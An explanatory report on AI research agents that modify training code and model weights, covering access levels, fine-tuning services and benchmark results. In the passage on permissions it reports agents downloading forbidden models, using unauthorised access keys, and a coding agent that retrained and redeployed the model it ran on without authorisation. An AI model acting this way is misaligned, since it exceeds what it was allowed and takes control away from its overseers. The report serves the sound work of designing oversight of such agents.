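# AI research agents that change training code and model weights

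## What does it mean for an AI agent to change how a model is trained?

An AI research agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files, launches experiments and acts on the results with little or no human help. Developers have begun to use such agents to work on AI itself. The agent receives a score to improve, a budget of computing time and the program that trains a neural network. It changes part of the program, runs it, checks the new score and tries something else, often many times. Depending on what the developer allows, the agent can change the network's design, the training data, the rule the network learns by, or the numbers inside a finished network.

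### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and their values determine what the network does. A small language model has about a billion weights. Before training, the weights are random, so the model's output is random too.

A language model reads text as tokens, short chunks produced by a separate program called the tokenizer. A typical token holds around 4 bytes (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Byte Language Models*), or roughly 4 characters of English. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss measures how far off these predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The loss on a single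 token is about 3.0 nats if the model gave the right token a probability of 5%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and zero if it gave 100%.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. The program takes a batch of text, computes the loss, and then works backwards through the arithmetic to find, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. These slopes together form the gradient. The program then moves each weight a short way in the downhill direction:

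new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2.0 becomes 0.48. The program updates all the weights this way at each step, and it runs thousands or millions of steps, each on new text.

An agent can change how a model is trained by changing the training text, the arithmetic applied to it, the loss function, the step size, or when the training loop stops. An agent with access to the weights can also overwrite them without running the loop.

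### Pretraining and post-training

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into one that people can use.

The difference between a base model and its post-trained version is large. PostTrainBench, a benchmark on which agents post-train small models, covers mathematics, coding, health questions and other skills. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that four small base models score 7.5% on average, while the versions post-trained by their makers score 51.1%.

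Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on examples of prompts with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources either method needs by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights, that addition might be the product of a 4,096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,096 matrix, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

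### What the training code decides

The training code is the program that defines the network, its data, its loss and the training procedure. The architecture is how many layers the network has, how wide they are, which operations they perform and how they connect. The optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a step, and the formula above is the simplest one. Adam, a very common optimiser, uses running averages of past gradients to give each weight its own step size. Hyperparameters are settings that the network does not learn from data, such as the learning rate or the number of examples in a batch. A training recipe is one complete set of these choices.

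The parts of a training recipe interact, which makes it harder to search for a good one. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes AgentNAS, a system that swaps pieces of a network in and out. Replacing a piece can change the network's size and therefore its best learning rate, so AgentNAS can also multiply the learning rate by a factor of 0.25 to 4, and on several tasks it chose a new value. An agent that compares two architectures at only one learning rate may just find out which one suits that rate better.

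It also matters which data the score comes from. Training data produce the gradients. Validation data, which the network never trains on, help to choose among recipes. Test data help to estimate how good the final choice is, but they no longer give a fair estimate once anyone uses them to choose. If an agent tries 100 equally good recipes and chance moves each validation score a little, the best score will be about two and a half standard deviations above average through luck alone. AgentNAS tries up to 320 candidates per task, so Jeong and colleagues select on validation scores and never show the test scores to the system.

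### The agent and its scaffold

A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the software that turns this text into action by passing commands to a computer, returning the output, storing notes and starting the next turn. The choice of scaffold can change a model's score considerably. Yu and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on PostTrainBench under several scaffolds, with ten hours and one graphics processor for each run. It scored 19.7% with OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, and 23.2% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. It scored 26.9% with Codex plus AutoTrainess, a set of ready-made procedures for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping a log. A score for GPT-5.4 as a research agent therefore measures the model and its scaffold together.

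### Bits per byte

When an agent works on pretraining, its score is often bits per byte. The loss per token will not do for comparing models with different tokenizers, because a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves the model fewer predictions, each of them harder. Bits per byte divides the total loss by the length of the raw text, which no tokenizer can change:

bits per byte = total loss in nats ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

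Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. A model with a loss of 3.0 nats per token on text that averages 4.5 bytes per token therefore scores 3.0 ÷ (0.693 × 4.5), or about 0.96 bits per byte. Lower scores are better. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens has a loss of 15 bits per token, or 3.33 bits per byte on the same text. Raw text takes 8 bits per byte, so a model that scores 0.96 could in principle be used to compress the text to about 12% of its original size.

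Bits per byte is not quite neutral between tokenizers, though researchers commonly treat it that way. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of tokenizer design, calls it "directly comparable across tokenisers". Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte is the product of tokens per byte and loss per token, and that the two factors do not cancel. They tested untrained models, which should have scored the same, and found that the score on English web text was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenizers, both with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training.

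Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared trained models that used 85 different tokenizers but the same network design and documents. If lower bits per byte meant a more capable model, bits per byte should correlate strongly and negatively with results on other tests. The correlation was +0.02 on a grammar test and −0.30 on a mathematics test, which was the strongest correlation among the four tests they tried.

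Bits per byte compares training recipes fairly when the tokenizer and the text stay fixed, because tokens per byte is then constant and the score is the loss in different units. If the agent may replace the tokenizer, part of an improvement can come from the tokenizer rather than from anything the network learned. The score measures how well the model predicts text, so a separate test is needed to show whether it answers questions better.

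### From a fixed list to open code

People were automating parts of this work long before language models could write programs. Automated machine learning tries out combinations of settings within ranges that a person sets. If the person allows four learning rates, three batch sizes and three optimisers, the search can only choose among those 36 combinations. Neural architecture search does the same for the layout of the network. Jeong and colleagues credit Zoph and Le with first showing, in the deep-learning era, that an automatic controller could find designs competitive with human ones, though it took a very large amount of computation. Later methods needed less. Some trained one oversized network and treated each candidate design as a part of it, while others kept a population of designs and improved it by mutation and selection.

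Researchers always wrote the list of options themselves, and they had to write a new one for each new kind of task. Several studies found that the choice of list mattered at least as much as the choice of search method. Real and colleagues tried to do without a list by assembling models from basic mathematical operations, but Jeong and colleagues describe the amount of computing this required as prohibitive.

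An agent that edits code has no such list, so it can try any change that it can write as a working program, such as a new kind of layer, a different loss or a reordering of the data. It is less clear how much of that freedom agents use. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) argues that language models struggle to write complex architectures that run, and that their proposals lean towards a narrow set of patterns from their training data.

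The AgentNAS experiments support the same conclusion. A language model first designs a network freely, and its designs improve quickly and then stall. The model then divides its best design into up to 20 slots with up to eight alternatives each, and a conventional evolutionary search explores the roughly 10^18 possible combinations. This second stage improved on the model's own design on 15 of 17 tasks, though some gains were tiny and came from single runs. On the task with the largest gain, the error rate fell from 45.1% to 38.7%. So the language model could write good parts but had not found the best way to combine them.

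AI research agents developed quickly. Huang, Vora and colleagues presented *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* at a workshop in December 2023 and published it the next year as *MLAgentBench* (2024). Its 13 tasks let an agent read and write files and run code, and the best agent succeeded 37.5% of the time. In August 2024, the company Sakana AI introduced *The AI Scientist* (2024), a system that proposed ideas in machine learning, ran the experiments and wrote up the results as papers. In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released RE-Bench, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes as seven research tasks that each take a person several hours. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) combined language models that propose programs with automatic scoring and an evolving store of the best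 attempts. It sped up one core operation in the Gemini models by 23%, cutting their training time by 1%.

Later work has overtaken all four. Most of MLAgentBench's tasks are single-file scripts, as *FML-bench* (2025) notes, and are very different from the code that developers use to train models. The AI Scientist's best-known success came from a 2025 version that no longer needed human-written starter code. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its three submissions scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop that accepts 70% of papers. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted in the main proceedings of a major language-research conference in 2025, with some human help on the manuscript. AlphaEvolve's 2025 results are no longer state of the art, though the system is still in use. Google made it generally available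 to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's (2025) announcement.

Tests of this kind now quickly become too easy to distinguish between more capable models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a February 2026 risk report by the AI company Anthropic, notes that the company's models had saturated most of its autonomy tests. Anthropic had to base its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

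By August 2026, agents had beaten human experts at speeding up the training of a model in the class of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and at training a stronger model under the supervision of a weaker one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists these results alongside autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's short loop in which an agent edits a small model's training code to improve a fixed metric. A program can check the answer in all of these tasks. Kirgis and colleagues tested work that is harder to score. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing, then asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers.

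## What can an agent change at each level of access?

A developer can give a research agent anything from a text box to the file that holds a model's weights. Four levels cover most arrangements, and a little notation separates them. Write the deployed system as a pair (p, W), where p is the prompt together with the software around the model, and W is the weights. The weights come from training:

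W = A(D, h)

A is the training algorithm, D is the training data, and h is the hyperparameters, which here include the choice of starting model. Prompt access lets the agent change the prompt p. Access to a fine-tuning interface lets it change D and some of h. Training-code access lets it change A. Direct weight access lets it change the weights W, so it can give them values that no training run produced.

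An invented task makes the levels easier to compare. A company runs a calendar assistant on a model with 4 billion weights. When a user types "dentist on Monday at half past three, 45 minutes", the model has to call a function in the company's software:

`create_event(title="Dentist", date="2026-12-14", start="15:30", minutes=45)`

The model gets 310 of 500 test requests right. In 120 cases it picks the right function but gets an argument wrong, for instance `start="half past three"`. In 50 it picks the wrong function, and in 20 it replies with text and doesn't call a function. The company asks an agent to raise the score.

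### Prompt access

At this level, the agent writes the instructions, the descriptions of the functions the model can call, any worked examples, and the code that handles the model's output, but it doesn't change the weights. It can read the model's replies and, on some services, the probabilities of individual tokens.

For the calendar, the agent could change the description of `start` to ask for 24-hour time, put five correct calls in the prompt, and add a program that returns malformed calls to the model with an error message. If it also controls the software that picks each token, it can prevent malformed calls by ruling out any token that would break the format. A call with the wrong time, such as `start="16:30"` for a 3:30 p.m. appointment, would still get through because its format is valid.

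Prompt changes are easy to undo, since the developer can just restore the old text. But the model has to process the extra instructions and examples again with every request, which takes extra computation.

### Fine-tuning interface access

On a hosted fine-tuning service, the user uploads a file of examples, picks a starting model and sets a few numbers, and the provider's own program does the training. The cloud provider Together AI has one of the longer lists of settings: the number of passes over the data, the batch size, the learning rate and how it changes over the run, the strength of weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero), a cap on the size of the gradient, and a rule for stopping early. It offers two training methods, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. It trains a LoRA addition by default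 and will update every weight on request. The interface has no field for the user's own code, a new loss or a different architecture. The user can therefore choose D freely, set part of h, and pick A from a short list.

Other services offer less control. For supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* lists three training settings: the number of passes over the data, the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* also lists three, with the size of the adapter (the added weights that are trained) in place of the batch size.

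OpenAI's reinforcement jobs do let an agent write some code, because the agent supplies the grader that scores each answer the model generates. The grader can be a text comparison, a Python script, another model with scoring instructions, or a formula that combines several of these. A script that grades calendar function calls might award 1 point for a fully correct call and 0.5 for the right function with a wrong argument. The grader determines which answers OpenAI's algorithm reinforces, but the agent cannot change how the algorithm turns scores into new weights.

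OpenAI is closing this route to its models, having stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026. Its remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Services for fine-tuning open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are still adding models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless model customization for Qwen3.5 models* (2026) announced supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the smallest with 4 billion weights.

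Together AI's *Function-calling fine-tuning* lists the same small model, so the calendar task could run there today. Each line of the training file holds a conversation and the functions available in it, with the correct call in place of the model's reply. An agent might write 4,000 such lines, many about awkward times and easily confused functions, and try three learning rates. Together AI estimates that a LoRA job with a few thousand examples takes 10 to 30 minutes on a model twice this size. The agent can read the loss during the job and test the model afterwards. But no setting makes an error in `start` count for more than an error in `title`, so the agent can only approximate this by adding more examples with difficult times.

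### A lower-level interface: Tinker

Thinking Machines' *Tinker* divides the work at a different point. The user writes the training loop and runs it on an ordinary computer, and Thinking Machines, an AI company, runs the model on its own graphics processors. The loop sends a few kinds of request: compute the gradient for this batch, update the weights, generate some answers, save the result. Between requests the user's program decides which examples come next, which loss to apply, how large a step to take and when to stop. In the notation, A splits into an outer loop that belongs to the user and an inner step that belongs to the provider:

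W at step t+1 = step(W at step t, gradient of the user's loss, settings for step t)

The inner step has firm limits. Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient* offers new training runs only with LoRA. The user chooses the size of the LoRA addition and which of three groups of layers receive one, but cannot add a layer or rearrange the network. The user can change the learning rate at every step but not the type of optimiser, because Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* accepts settings only for the one chosen when the run was created, either Adam or an alternative called Dimuon. To switch, the user has to save the weights and start a new run from them, which discards the running averages the old optimiser had built up.

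Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how a user can write a new loss even though the model runs on someone else's machines. Let ℓᵢ be the log-probability that the model gives to the i-th target token, and let L be the user's loss.

1. The provider runs the model and sends back every ℓᵢ.
2. The user's computer calculates L, and then gᵢ, the rate at which L changes as ℓᵢ changes.
3. The provider runs the model again and computes the gradient of Σ gᵢℓᵢ, treating each gᵢ as a constant.

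By the chain rule, this is exactly the gradient of the user's loss:

∂L/∂W = Σ gᵢ × ∂ℓᵢ/∂W

If the loss on one token is ℓ², for example, and ℓ is currently −0.5, then its derivative g is 2ℓ, or −1. The provider needs only that number and never sees the formula. Running the model an extra time increases computation by half and can make a step take up to three times as long. A newer option, still in alpha, uploads the loss function to the provider's servers where they support it. It rejects functions that branch on their input values or call outside libraries.

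An agent working on the calendar could now weight the tokens of `start` five times as heavily as the rest. It could also write a loss that depends only on how the model ranks the correct function against the three it tends to confuse with it. It could not penalise activity in the network's middle layers, because the loss receives only the data and the log-probabilities. Money would hardly limit the number of attempts. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists a price of $0.737 per million training tokens for Qwen3.5-4B, so three passes over 4,000 examples of 500 tokens each would cost about $4.40.

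Tinker therefore lies between fine-tuning interface access and training-code access. Karpathy, who wrote autoresearch, estimated that users keep about 90% of algorithmic control, VentureBeat reported. That figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and it suits post-training better than pretraining, where much of what researchers want to change is the architecture and the optimiser. Providers also differ in what they let users change. Fireworks AI has a custom-loss request that works like Tinker's, while Together AI's *Client SDK Overview* describes a similar client that can train all the weights. The clearest test for training-code access is whether the agent can rewrite the network and the update rule.

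### Training-code access

At this level, the agent writes all or part of the program A, and running A changes the weights. How much of A the agent may edit varies widely.

At the narrowest level of access, an agent can change only the optimiser. This makes results easy to interpret, since any gain must come from the optimiser or its settings. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models on an optimiser task.

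An agent with one editable file can change much more. In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) puts the network, the optimiser and the training loop in a single file that the agent may rewrite freely. A second file prepares the data, trains the tokenizer and computes the score. The agent may read this file but is told not to change it. The agent may therefore change A and h but not D, which gives it less control over the training text than a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service has, so the four levels are not strictly nested.

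An agent can change the most when it starts from an empty folder. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides a base model, a target test and a graphics processor, but no starter code, training data or settings, so the agent has to choose A, D and h. It cannot choose p, because the researchers fix the test's prompt template so that any gain has to come from training. One of the tests closely resembles the calendar task, in that the model must produce a function call with exactly the right arguments. On this test, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average score of four base models from 1.5% to 75.9%.

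A developer can also let the agent step in while training is under way. The agent watches the loss, pauses the run, changes the data, the learning rate or even the network, and resumes. The final weights then come from a chain of algorithms:

W₁ = A₁(D₁, h₁), then W₂ = A₂(W₁, D₂, h₂)

Reproducing W₂ requires both versions of the code, the exact moment of the switch, and the optimiser's state, since Adam behaves differently for a while if it restarts without its running averages.

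If the calendar agent can edit the whole program, it could add a small output layer to the network that chooses directly among the company's twelve functions, instead of having the model generate a function name token by token. Neither Together AI's hosted service nor Tinker allows this change. To use the new layer, the company might have to adapt the software that serves the model, because standard serving software is built for standard networks.

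### Direct weight access

The calendar model, stored at two bytes per weight, is a file of about 8 gigabytes. An agent with direct weight access can read or replace any number in the file. It can set a whole layer to zero, average two trained copies of the model, or add a correction to a single matrix.

It has no gradient to tell it which numbers to change, so it needs some other way to find them. Suppose the agent works out that a request to move an appointment reaches a certain matrix M as the list of numbers k, and that the model would pick the right function if M turned k into v. It can then replace M with

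M′ = M + (v − Mk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The edited matrix M′ maps k to exactly v. For any other input x, the output shifts by (v − Mk) × (kᵀx)/(kᵀk). An input orthogonal to k is unaffected, and one that resembles k shifts almost as much as k does. Requests to cancel an appointment may closely resemble requests to move one, so the agent could repair one function and damage the other in the same edit.

In practice this level overlaps with the others. A training program has to load and save weights, so an agent that can write one can usually also write a program that edits weights. The agents in PostTrainBench submit a finished set of weights, which they could in principle edit directly. An autoresearch agent gains nothing from doing so, because each experiment trains a fresh model and only the code carries over. Some fine-tuning services also make direct access possible. Together AI and Thinking Machines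 let users download the weights they have trained, which an agent can then edit if it has a large enough computer of its own. OpenAI returns only the name of a model to call. A developer who wants to limit an agent to fine-tuning therefore has to make sure it can't download the weights.

### Permissions that vary independently

Two agents at the same level of access can differ widely in what they can do, because the level does not determine several of their other permissions.

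Internet access lets an agent find papers, code and public datasets of function calls, but also test questions and finished models. Rank and colleagues allow internet access. In one run they describe, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a coding dataset and then wrote its own filter to keep the test problems out of the training data.

The computing budget can apply to the whole job or to each experiment. PostTrainBench gives the agent ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, to divide as it chooses. Karpathy gives every experiment five minutes, which allows about a hundred overnight. A short limit on each run also changes which recipe performs best, since a small network that completes many training steps in that time may beat a larger one that would do better given a day.

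A rule about other models has to cover an agent that asks a stronger model to write training examples or grade answers, and one that submits that model's weights as its own work. PostTrainBench forbids fine-tuning any model except the one supplied. Rank and colleagues still caught some agents downloading ready-made instruction-tuned models, and others generating training data with access keys they were not authorised to use. Even a complete ban on other models leaves a gap, because the agent is itself a large language model. If it writes the 4,000 calendar examples, some of its ability passes to the small model.

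Agents can also have different levels of access to the evaluator. An agent may see only a final score, run the test whenever it likes, read the test's code, or edit that code. Rank and colleagues let agents run the evaluation but not modify it, and use a language model to check each run for cheating. A run that fails the check gets the base model's score. Keeping a copy of the evaluator where the agent cannot reach it gives better protection than telling the agent to leave a file alone. The calendar company could give the agent 250 of its 500 requests and keep the rest on another machine.

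Deployment access lets an agent put its changes into use. New weights in a folder don't affect users until someone points the live application at them. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a coding agent that had access to the application's code, the training tools, the weights and the deployment path. The agent was asked only to fix wrong outputs, but it retrained and replaced the model, which was also the model it ran on. Irregular argues that developers should control both training and deployment, because each can be legitimate on its own while the two together produce a lasting change that nobody authorised. In the calendar example, the company could deny the agent write access to the folder from which the live assistant loads its weights.

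The table assumes that the agent has no permissions beyond the level shown.

| Access | Free | Agent writes | Agent only reads | Stays fixed | Calendar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | p | Instructions, examples, surrounding software | Replies, sometimes token probabilities | W | Ask for 24-hour time; reject malformed calls |
| Hosted fine-tuning | D, part of h | Training examples, a few settings, sometimes a grader | Loss, replies of the trained model | A, apart from a short menu | Upload 4,000 correct calls; try three learning rates |
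| Tinker | D, most of h, part of A | Training loop, loss, order of the data | Log-probabilities, replies | Architecture, LoRA, the choice of two optimisers | Count errors in `start` five times as heavily |
| Training code | A and h, often D | Network, optimiser, loss, pipeline | Training logs, usually the evaluator | Budget, evaluator, any files the developer closes | Add an output layer that picks the function |
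| Direct weights | W | Individual weights | Test results | Architecture, unless the agent can also edit the code | Correct one matrix so that "move" requests reach the right function |

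## How do agents improve pretraining by editing the code?

Agents that edit training code improve pretraining by trial and error. This takes hundreds of experiments, so each one has to be short, and most of the evidence comes from small models that train in minutes.

### Autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, is close to the simplest version that works. It needs one graphics processor and uses a stripped-down copy of nanochat, Karpathy's open-source program for training a small chat model. The agent rewrites the training file, `train.py`, which has about 630 lines according to the online publication Garry's List. It doesn't change the file that handles data and scoring. The human edits a third file, `program.md`, which contains instructions in ordinary English. Once the search is running, the human steers it only through those instructions.

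The agent repeats five steps:

1. Read the training file and the earlier results, and choose a change.
2. Edit `train.py`.
3. Train a new model for five minutes, not counting startup and compilation.
4. Measure its bits per byte on the validation text.
5. Save the edit if the score beats the best so far. Otherwise restore the previous version.

The agent edits the training file and keeps the new version only if it scores lower than the current one. It runs about twelve experiments an hour without stopping to ask questions.

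An edit can lower the score within the time limit by making each training step improve the model more, or by making steps faster so that more of them fit.

Both kinds appear in an annotated chart from Karpathy's repository, which Garry's List reproduces. The chart covers 83 experiments run over about seven hours, and the agent kept 15 of them. One early successful change halved the batch from 524,000 tokens to 262,000, which gives twice as many steps for the same amount of text. The agent also lengthened the final phase of training, when the learning rate falls, from 50% of the run to 70%. It doubled the output layer's learning rate from 0.004 to 0.008 and switched to nine layers without changing their width.

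The agent also changed attention, the operation by which a model uses earlier tokens to predict the next one. In some layers of this network, attention is limited to a window of the most recent tokens. The agent cut this window from half of the available text to a quarter, and then to an eighth, or 256 tokens. A shorter window needs less arithmetic, so more training steps fit into the five minutes.

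Most of these edits changed a number already in the file. A conventional search could have found the same edits if someone had listed the right settings and ranges in advance, but the agent worked out for itself which numbers were worth changing.

Karpathy also ran the agent for two days on a 12-layer model. Verdent, a software company, cites VentureBeat's count of 700 experiments for that run. Karpathy reported that about 20 changes lowered the validation loss and that they also worked on a network twice as deep. Together, the changes cut the time to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. Some of the changes fixed Karpathy's own oversights. For example, one part of the attention code lacked a multiplier, which left the model's attention spread too thinly. The 11% is more impressive because Karpathy had already spent a lot of time tuning this code by hand.

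The keep-or-revert rule is crude, though. It evaluates each edit on one run, so it can keep an edit that scored well by chance. It also discards any edit that would help only in combination with another, and a single agent that always works from the current best version can't easily return to an abandoned branch.

### Specialists with a shared record

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a team of agents instead of a single agent to improve three public training programs. Parameter Golf is an OpenAI contest to train the best text predictor whose code and compressed weights total at most 16 megabytes. NanoChat-D12 is the 12-layer version of nanochat, scored by CORE, which combines results on a set of language tests. CIFAR-10 Airbench96 trains an image classifier to 96% accuracy as quickly as possible.

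| Task | Limits on each trial | Start | Best | Change | Trials | Improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | 16 MB; 10 minutes each for training and evaluation, on eight H100s | 1.0810 bits per byte | 1.0722 | −0.81% | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12 | 90 minutes on eight H100s | 0.1618 CORE | 0.2244 | +38.7% | 200 | 5 |
| Airbench96 | Average accuracy of at least 96% | 26.36 seconds | 25.15 seconds | −4.59% | 97 | 4 |

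Parameter Golf had ten specialists, covering areas such as the architecture, optimiser, tokenizer and weight compression, and the other tasks had five each. All ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and differed only in their prompts. The architecture prompt, for instance, puts the agent in charge of the layers and how they connect, forbids changes to the optimiser and the data, and discourages edits that change only one number.

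At the start of each session, the specialist received the best score so far, a leaderboard, a summary of earlier hypotheses and the ten most recent trials, including the error message from any crash. It could start from the current best version of the program or an older one. It could check an edit's syntax and file size without using a graphics processor before submitting a trial, which the evaluator ran outside the specialist's control. Ning and colleagues chose the roles and wrote the prompts beforehand, and did not choose, repair or overrule any trial during the search.

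Ning and colleagues call the shared record the lineage. To test how much it mattered, they ran 200 Parameter Golf trials under each of four arrangements. Specialists with the record scored best, at 1.0731 (lower is better), followed by ten identical agents with the record at 1.0745 and a single agent at 1.0754. Specialists without the record did worst, at 1.0774. They made three improvements, compared with 16 for the specialists who had it, and then ran 125 trials without making another.

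Overruns help to explain the gap between specialists who could see earlier results and those who could not. The current best recipe already used nearly all of the ten minutes allowed for evaluation. Specialists who could not see this from earlier results went over the limit in 61.5% of their trials, compared with 19% for those who could. The record of earlier results was not enough by itself, because the ten identical agents had it and still went over in 59% of trials. Each arrangement had only one run, so the small difference between ten identical agents and one agent could easily be chance. The gap between the two groups of specialists is larger.

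Failed trials were useful when the evaluator returned a precise reason. Parameter Golf lets a model keep learning from the test text, as long as the evaluator scores each stretch before the model learns from it. In trial 587, an agent added a new term to the loss used for this learning. The score improved, but the files were 2,056 bytes over the limit. In trial 596, the agents freed enough space elsewhere to bring a similar recipe about 4,000 bytes under the limit, with a slightly better score. Of the 1,197 trials across the three tasks, 45 set a new best, 592 ran properly without doing so, and most of the other 560 crashed or broke a limit.

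The 38.7% gain on NanoChat looks much larger than the others, but it is hard to interpret. A systems specialist noticed that the layers with short attention windows were using a slow software routine. Giving all 12 layers a full-length window let them use a fast routine, which saved time even though longer windows need more arithmetic. (The autoresearch agent had gained time by shortening its windows, so the faster choice probably depends on the underlying software.) Later specialists used the saved time to train on more text, raising the recipe's target ratio of tokens to weights from 12 to 100 and then to 130.

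A faster attention routine is unlikely to account for training on eleven times as much text. The original recipe probably finished well before its 90-minute limit, and training it for longer would have raised its score too. Ning and colleagues compare the final recipe with one run of the original at its original length. A run of the original that used the full 90 minutes would show how much the agents' other edits contributed.

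Part of the Airbench96 speed-up also has little to do with learning, because the agents removed accuracy checks that served only for logging. They then shortened training and raised the learning rate, which cut one trial to 25.17 seconds but lowered accuracy below 96%. A faster warm-up restored the accuracy.

The Parameter Golf result is small but easier to interpret, because the agents started from a public record. Earlier entrants had lowered the score from 1.2244, the result of OpenAI's basic recipe, to 1.0810. The agents lowered it by a further 0.0088, about 6% of the earlier improvement. The 900 trials used up to 2,400 processor-hours, since each ran for at most 20 minutes on eight processors.

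### A contest with a human record

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a closer comparison with people because it has a long public history of human attempts. Contestants use eight H100s to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss on web text as fast as they can. METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents as of April 2026. Contestants also developed the Muon optimiser in the speedrun, and the developers of the larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later adopted it.

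Prime Intellect used a separate track of this contest, in which contestants may change only the optimiser, the learning rate and its schedule, weight decay and the initial weights. The data and the architecture are fixed. The model has 124 million weights, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach a validation loss of 3.28.

Most entries build on Muon. An ordinary optimiser with momentum moves each matrix of weights along M, a running average of its gradients. A few directions in M are usually much stronger than the rest and dominate the step. Muon evens them out. By the singular value decomposition,

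M = UΣVᵀ

where Σ holds the strength of each direction. Muon moves the weights along UVᵀ instead, which keeps the directions and sets all their strengths to 1. Computing this exactly is slow, so the program applies a short polynomial to the matrix several times. Each application turns a strength x into

ax + bx³ + cx⁵

With a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after one application and 0.999 after two.

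Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a first attempt in the spring. Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 worked for about two weeks, with access to the contest's public submissions. They made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 processors. Claude got down to 2,930 steps and Codex to 2,950, when the best human result was 2,990.

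Claude's best recipe combined Contra-Muon, a Muon variant that a contestant had just published, with an older optimiser called SOAP for some of the matrices. It also set a minimum size for each update relative to the weights. Claude then removed components one at a time to see which still helped, and found that some were harmful. Removing them and retuning some settings saved about 20 training steps.

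People intervened about 100 times during these runs, mostly to check on the agents but sometimes to restart them or correct a broken rule. One restart led Claude to look again at the public submissions, where it found Contra-Muon. So the record shows what agents can do with regular human help and a steady supply of other people's ideas.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes the stricter rules of the company's 153-run test. Each agent had eight H200s and no internet access. It had the training script, a rulebook and the information that a better method existed, but no description of that method. To set a record, it had to train its recipe eight times, using random seeds it could not change. The average loss had to be below 3.27859, slightly under the target, so that a recipe would pass by luck only about once in a thousand tries.

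The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726. The share of the gap it closed is therefore

(3,290 − 2,726) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 ÷ 690 ≈ 82%

Both ends of this scale are a little uncertain. The starting recipe takes 3,250 steps under the contest's own rule and 3,290 under Prime Intellect's stricter one. The 2,600 figure came from a submission that had not yet been accepted. The track also does not limit how long a step takes, so an optimiser that needs 17% fewer steps may not train the model 17% faster.

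The table shows some of the results from Prime Intellect's August leaderboard.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Gap closed | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 811 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 292 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (Kimi Code scaffold) | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 713 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 427 | 3.0 |
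| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 963 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 185 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 7.2% | 187 | 1.6 |

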